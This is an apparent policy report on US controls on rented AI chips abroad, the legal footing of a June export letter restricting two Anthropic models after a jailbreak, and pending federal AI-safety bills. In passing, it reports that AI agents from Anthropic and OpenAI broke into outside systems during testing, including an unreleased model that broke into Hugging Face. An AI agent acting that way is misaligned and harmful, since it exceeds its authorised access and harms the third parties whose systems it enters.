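The administration was already drafting a rule in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. Lutnick's Commerce Department resisted. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump approved action in May, in August and on November 5 against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips, and that Lutnick and Kessler, the head of BIS, delayed it. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China", while Bessent, Hegseth and two other senior officials argued for them. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

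The quarrel became public after a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia and had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips to China, which the company denies. On November 12, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls that suspicion groundless, and Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. On November 13, Bessent complained on television that his deputy had been pressing for months to blacklist Megaspeed but that "Commerce has the pen", as quoted in Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

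When the rule came out, BIS (2026) announced that it had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips* reports that Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, thought the episode might point to a breakdown in coordination between agencies. Trump declined to take a side, telling reporters that he could not call either view wrong.

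The split still matters because BIS will handle the licence applications and must judge them case by case. A department that resisted the rule could weaken it by granting licences freely, although other departments can object.

On November 23, Commerce added Megaspeed and six companies linked to it to its trade blacklist, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would challenge the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The listing probably had little effect on Megaspeed's purchases, since the Commerce and Justice departments say Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*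 noted that the administration had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid a clash with Beijing.

### When a data centre needs a licence

The new control covers advanced chips and the servers that contain them. Anyone who exports this equipment, or passes it on abroad, needs a licence if they know it will go to an overseas data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to certain companies. These companies, or their parent companies, have their headquarters in Macau or one of the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, which include China, Russia and Iran. BIS adds up the computing power that all such companies receive at one data centre, or across "linked" data centres that share work as a single system.

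The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a Japanese cloud company imports 5,000 chips for a bank in Tokyo, and a year later the bank cancels and a Beijing company rents 1,000 of them. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, so the cloud company needs a licence even though no chip has moved. According to Holland & Knight, the control also applies when a customer from another country uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company or to supply it with models.

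BIS exempted systems that only rank or recommend products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Chinese shopping and video companies can therefore keep renting chips to choose what users see, but not to generate new text or video.

Exporters must also ask how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, so exporters no longer benefit from not asking. The presumption will be hard on companies that rent out only space, power and cooling for other people's servers, since they may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Malaysia's trade ministry did not have details of data centres' Chinese customers in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US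 rule* (2026).

Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The threat is strongest for operators that need more American chips, though Commerce could still blacklist those that already have enough.

BIS also claimed that an older rule already required a licence if a Chinese company had bought the chips, even indirectly, or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advised companies that had broken that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) called such claims about past deployments contestable, and they do not fit well with BIS's earlier advice to cloud companies. It is also unclear whether BIS can regulate remote access at all without a new law.

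### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Nvidia's H100 and H200 each have a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

TechCrunch put the number at about 750 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Fewer of the more powerful Blackwell chips are needed to reach the same total.

Frontier training clusters are far larger than 760 H100s. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, roughly the size at which Biden's 2023 order required owners to report, has about 130 times as much computing power. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But they could repeat DeepSeek's main training run for V3 in about five months, and perform 10^25 operations, the level at which Anthropic now wants regulation to begin, in a little over a year.

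The threshold therefore covers much more than frontier training. Even if a Blackwell counted for no more than an H100, INF Tech's rental would have been three times the threshold and Tencent's about 20 times.

BIS said it aimed to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A low chip threshold suits that aim because it leaves less room for splitting up an order. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres, as long as none of them had other customers from the listed countries. It could use those chips to run a finished model for customers or to try out many small experiments, but it could not easily combine them for one training run without linking the data centres.

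The threshold is harder to reconcile with the administration's chip sales. BIS had licensed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to buy 75,000 H200s each, almost 100 times the computing power that now requires a licence to rent. The two policies don't strictly contradict each other, because BIS makes the decision under both. But if the purpose is to deny Chinese companies the newest chips while selling them older ones, a threshold that counts only computing power is imprecise, because it doesn't distinguish rented H200s from rented Blackwells.

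### Five more countries

The second main part of the rule depends on where the chips are going, whatever their use. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to let chips leak to prohibited users. Exports to about 40 countries already required a licence, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight wrote that exporters also need a licence for the United Arab Emirates unless everyone involved has prior approval.

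Buyers in the first five countries do not need a licence if they or their parent company are headquartered in the United States. The exporter must instead send BIS a monthly report on the recipients, products and quantities, according to National Law Review (2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centre in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for a licence. American companies still cannot serve Chinese customers freely. WilmerHale pointed out that the separate control on data centres has no exception for American operators. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) described an earlier version that would have exempted American operators that blocked users in China.

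Malaysia has the most to lose in the region because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Shares in MN Holdings, one of its data-centre companies, fell by as much as 19 per cent on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The government reacted more calmly. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply and said the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, though he also asked Washington to explain how it would work. The bank CIMB's worst case is a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. It estimated that this would take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027, a modest loss for the whole economy, according to The Straits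 Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

BIS also threatened import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. The Malaysian government therefore has a reason to police its data centres, and it plans to make them disclose how many restricted chips they import.

### The end of the control on weights

In the same document BIS formally repealed Biden's Diffusion Rule, including control 4E091 on model weights. It kept the provision that applies American controls to many advanced chips made abroad. The new rule replaces Biden's worldwide licence requirement with restrictions on certain customers and countries.

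The government has therefore tightened its control of computing power while dropping its only written rule on weights. An American developer can now copy a closed model's weights to a data centre in most foreign countries without meeting the security conditions that Biden's officials had set. The immediate loss is small, because nobody had enforced the control. Officials can still try to restrict a particular model by letter, as they did in June.

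The new rule makes it harder to train a model on rented chips, but it does nothing to stop someone from sending an existing model's weights to China. The threshold also offers little protection against a hostile agency that has stolen weights, since 760 chips are enough to run a frontier model for many users.

### Slowing rivals without losing customers

Bessent cited both aims of US policy in defending the rule, saying that leakage of computing power "hurts our great companies" and helps China in the AI race. Tan argued in more detail that Chinese developers who rent American chips can match American models sooner and take customers from the companies that built them, and that the same computing power can serve military and intelligence work. A single restriction can therefore protect both sales and security, whereas the June cut-off of Fable 5 did not protect both.

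However, chipmakers lose some of their market, and Nvidia had lobbied against restricting remote access, arguing that it would backfire on the United States. The restrictions could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, which require no American paperwork, though China currently has few to export. Beijing could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths. It controls 93 per cent of world production of magnets, which American weapons makers need.

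Tan also objected that if Washington cuts off rented chips now, it cannot threaten to do so later, when Chinese AI may be more dangerous. But the threat was losing value while Chinese companies used the chips to train their best models. The companies were also trying to reserve overseas capacity before the rule came out, according to a Reuters report cited by The Tech Portal, so they evidently expected the rule to hurt them.

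The new control's largest gap is in the United States. Renting chips in Virginia to a Chinese company is not an export under current rules, so the control covers only data centres abroad. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American data centres instead. Washington might benefit from that, because it can collect intelligence from American cloud companies more easily than from Malaysian ones. For the same reason, Chinese companies have probably preferred to rent elsewhere.

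BIS had not announced any changes to the rule by early December, and it is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Its first decisions on existing data centres will be difficult, because Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. If BIS refuses licences, operators will have to break those contracts or risk losing access to American chips. If it grants most licences, Chinese companies will keep much of the computing power that the Treasury wanted to take away.

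## The legal power to stop a model: export law and three bills before Congress

No federal statute expressly lets the US government order a developer to withdraw an AI model. When Lutnick wanted to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, he used export law, which restricts access by foreigners but not by Americans in the United States. If Anthropic had already checked its customers' citizenship, it could have kept selling both models to Americans and permanent residents that evening without fixing the jailbreak. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

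### The two grounds of the June letter

Lutnick cited a statute and a regulation, according to an article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. The statute, section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, tells the Commerce Department to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and allows interim controls. Congress gave the is-informed letter as an example of an interim control, so Lutnick had good legal support for sending one. But the section applies to technologies that agencies have identified through a joint process that includes public comment. Commerce asked for comments on AI in 2018, years before anything like Fable 5 existed, and would have to argue that this met the requirement.

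Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

### Is a model "technology"?

Congress defined technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of another item, such as a blueprint for an engine. Weights fit that definition fairly well, since nobody can run a model without them. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves. Mayer Brown noted that Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and that Lutnick did not identify any item that someone would need these models to make or use. The regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, so the word cannot have meant AI models.

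Commerce also faced a dilemma over Fable 5. The regulations exempt software and technology that a company has made available to the general public. If giving someone access to a model counts as handing it over, Anthropic had handed Fable 5 to anyone who subscribed, which looks a lot like publication. If access does not count, there was no export to control. The dilemma doesn't arise for Mythos 5, because only selected partners could use it.

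### Is answering a question an export?

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if the provider does not transfer the technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on the opinions, and all three are still on the BIS website.

The deemed export rule leads to the same result for foreigners inside the United States. It applies only when technology is released, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5 customers saw only the model's answers, not the underlying technology.

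Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, since a rival can reconstruct part of a model's ability from its answers. The Harvard Law Review contributor answered this with an analogy to software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports leave object code out. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a release. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation takes thousands of accounts and millions of questions, and officials could reasonably treat access on that scale differently from one customer's use.

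Sending the weights to a foreign data centre would be a much easier case for Commerce, because something does leave the country.

### Can a rule about a few countries support a worldwide ban?

Section 744.22 concerns the spy agencies of a short list of countries, but the letter covered everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident, as well as companies incorporated abroad. Lutnick did not explain what military-intelligence use he expected. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave him a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on that basis.

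The government would answer that spies lie about where they are. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts, so a British billing address proves little about who is using the account. That is a fair point, but American addresses can be faked too, and export law cannot stop a company from serving customers it believes to be Americans in the United States.

Lutnick could also have imposed a narrower requirement on June 12. In his second letter, on June 26, he exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees and those of certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5.

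### The government's best argument

Commerce would do better to start from what a model produces. According to Harvard Law Review, law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer could be "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop something the regulations control. It would then not matter whether the user had received the model, because the user would have received the answer. The regulations already control technology for developing some kinds of hacking software. If Fable 5 explained to a customer in Moscow how to build such software, Anthropic might well have exported controlled technology.

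This theory is closer to the danger officials described, but it doesn't legally justify the letter. Lutnick restricted two named models and did not mention any type of answer. An answer that nobody has yet requested is at most potential access. The rules on hacking software also exempt information shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack, and Anthropic said the work in Amazon's report was defensive in this sense.

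Procedure favoured the government more. Congress exempted most export controls from the usual court review of agency decisions, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security. Even so, Commerce's position was weak on the most important point. It probably had no power to stop a Canadian from asking Fable 5 a question, though it could probably have stopped Anthropic from sending the weights abroad.

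### Legion LegalTech v. United States

No court has decided whether that is right. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, brought the only lawsuit that raised the question. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to set the directive aside. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reported that Legion's developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5 and that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic was not a party to the case.

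Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control act and the emergency-powers law behind most sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that no export classification covered cloud access to a model, and that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has barred presidents from restricting under the emergency-powers law. That bar would not limit an order based only on the export-control act, as Lutnick's letter was.

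Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that the company voluntarily dropped the case after the government lifted the order. Commerce therefore never had to defend its theory and remains free to use it again. Mayer Brown suggested a more orderly method, in which BIS could publish technical criteria for models of concern in a category of the regulations reserved for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know in advance which models needed a licence, though BIS would still have to show that access is an export.

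### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, now before Congress, would deal with that last problem by amending the 2018 statute so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill alone is weak evidence of that, since its sponsors may only want to remove doubt. But according to WilmerHale, BIS lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law, and an agency has little reason to lobby for a power it is sure it has.

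The doubt also affects the November rule on rented chips, though less severely. That rule covers hardware that has physically left the United States and treats a new use of it as a new transfer, whereas in June Commerce had no exported object on which to base its claim. BIS also used the rule to give itself another power to send is-informed letters, covering specified items going to particular people or places.

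Even if the Remote Access Security Act became law, Commerce would still have to establish that a model is a controlled item, and it still could not restrict American users.

### The First Amendment

A law that clearly covered models would raise a First Amendment question that the June dispute left open. The amendment protects publishing, and courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission to publish. In the 1990s the government required licences to export encryption software. Programmers sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

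Weights are harder to classify. They are billions of numbers that nobody writes or can read, so they look more like a machine part than an essay. But researchers publish them to share their findings, and others study them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considered the question unsettled but argued that Congress should still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights.

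The Supreme Court described such protections in 1965, when it limited the power of state film censors. A censor had to decide quickly, go to court himself if he wanted to ban a film, and prove that the ban was justified. An AI law that followed this pattern would set a short deadline for the government's review and leave the final decision to a judge. The question matters most for open-weight developers, who publish their models. Restrictions on a closed model raise a different question, whether customers have a right to receive its answers.

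### What Europe can do

The European Union already has a law for this purpose. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission test general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

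The Commission's power depends on where a company sells a model, not on who uses it. It therefore covers both American and Chinese developers, and protects European customers equally from domestic and foreign criminals. But developers do not need approval before release, an order would stop sales only in the EU, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The first test may come soon. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as this month, after both disclosed break-ins by their agents during tests. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts such tests outside the Act. If they are right, the Act has the same gap as the US early-access framework, which applies only once a model is nearly finished.

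### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for a federal law on frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is revising the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model.

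| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What triggers a review | Being a large developer of models above 10^26 operations (July text) | The planned release of an advanced model | Use of a model inside the company, or its release |
| Approval before release | No, but officials could block a model in an emergency | Yes, for every advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |
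| Stricter state laws | Stay in force under the November revision | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, a developer would publish its own safety plan, undergo annual outside audits and report incidents, according to PolicyRisk. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defined this as a risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $10 million.

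The July version covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later substantial modification, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Unless Trahan changes the threshold, the bill could miss models near the frontier, as Biden's export control on weights would have.

Schiff's bill would create a true licensing system. Hashim and colleagues thought it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That is a fair description of June and July, when officials lifted the controls on Fable 5 and cleared GPT-5.6 for wider release, but under the bill a developer could read the criteria in a statute and would know whom to ask. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argued that binding rules are needed because of a "collective action problem", in which companies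 that put safety first fall behind those that don't.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its reviews would begin before a company uses a model internally, so evaluators could see unreleased models like the one that broke into Hugging Face. The act would also fill a gap in the computer-crime laws by making developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. CAISI could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain human oversight of their research. Hashim and colleagues pointed out that this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

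The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act almost at once, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, those provisions would start in September 2028. At the rate Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, models' hacking ability would double almost four times in those 18 months. The FRONTIER Act could start sooner, since the July version gave officials 180 days to write the main rules. The timing of Schiff's system would depend on how fast a new agency could set standards and find qualified testers.

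### Objections from supporters of speed

The MONITOR Act conflicts most directly with Trump's policy, since he wrote into his June order that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Sacks had objected that even voluntary reviews could make the United States lose the race, and compulsory reviews would delay every developer, including those that now decline to take part. Schiff says he wants oversight that does not weaken the country's ability to compete with China. His rules would stop a careless American company from overtaking a careful one, but they would not slow DeepSeek or Z.ai.

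Limits on how fast capabilities grow, like those in the SAFE AI Act, amount to the slowdown Trump rejected in September. Maloy's support shows that the idea isn't limited to Democrats. Maloy stressed clear rules and an outside check on companies' work, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is how far it should override state law. Obernolte had presented the bill as a single national framework. The July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, but Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under the revision, a company could face both federal audits and stricter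 ones in New York. This removes the main benefit the bill offered the industry, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Some rival proposals try to limit the delay. Under a bill by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but an understaffed NSA would approve models by default.

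Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Under it, Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage, and no other official could suspend a model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The draft would have ruled out a letter like Lutnick's and would override some state laws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in both, but requiring a judge's approval would also largely answer the First Amendment objection. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

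Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown after an incident. His bill avoids delaying releases, but it leaves out incidents that occur during structured testing. It would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before he introduced the bill.

### What the midterm election changed

In November Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January 3 Democrats will decide which bills come to a vote, and they will be able to call witnesses and issue subpoenas without Trump's consent. These powers may soon force the government to explain the June letter and the secret testing framework.

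Passing a law will still be hard. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules because existing powers were sufficient, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If he vetoed a bill, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override the veto. Attaching AI rules to a spending or defence bill that he wants to sign may be more promising.

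Trump's claim that he has enough power is hard to reconcile with June, when his Commerce Secretary had to stretch a rule about foreign spies to deal with a jailbreak that any American could use. On the day Trump made the claim, Senate Republican leader John Thune told reporters that Congress could set guardrails without harming the country's ability to stay ahead. Thune was then negotiating a bill with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would require developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions.

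Republicans have a last chance to write the law themselves before the new Congress meets. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's bill by then, with $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Democrats feared such an attempt even before the election. Democrats will control both chambers in a month, so they have little reason to accept a bill that overrides stronger state laws.

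The states may act first. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments, and all three main bills would leave stricter state rules in place. States cannot control exports, but they can regulate what companies sell to their residents, a power Commerce lacked in June.
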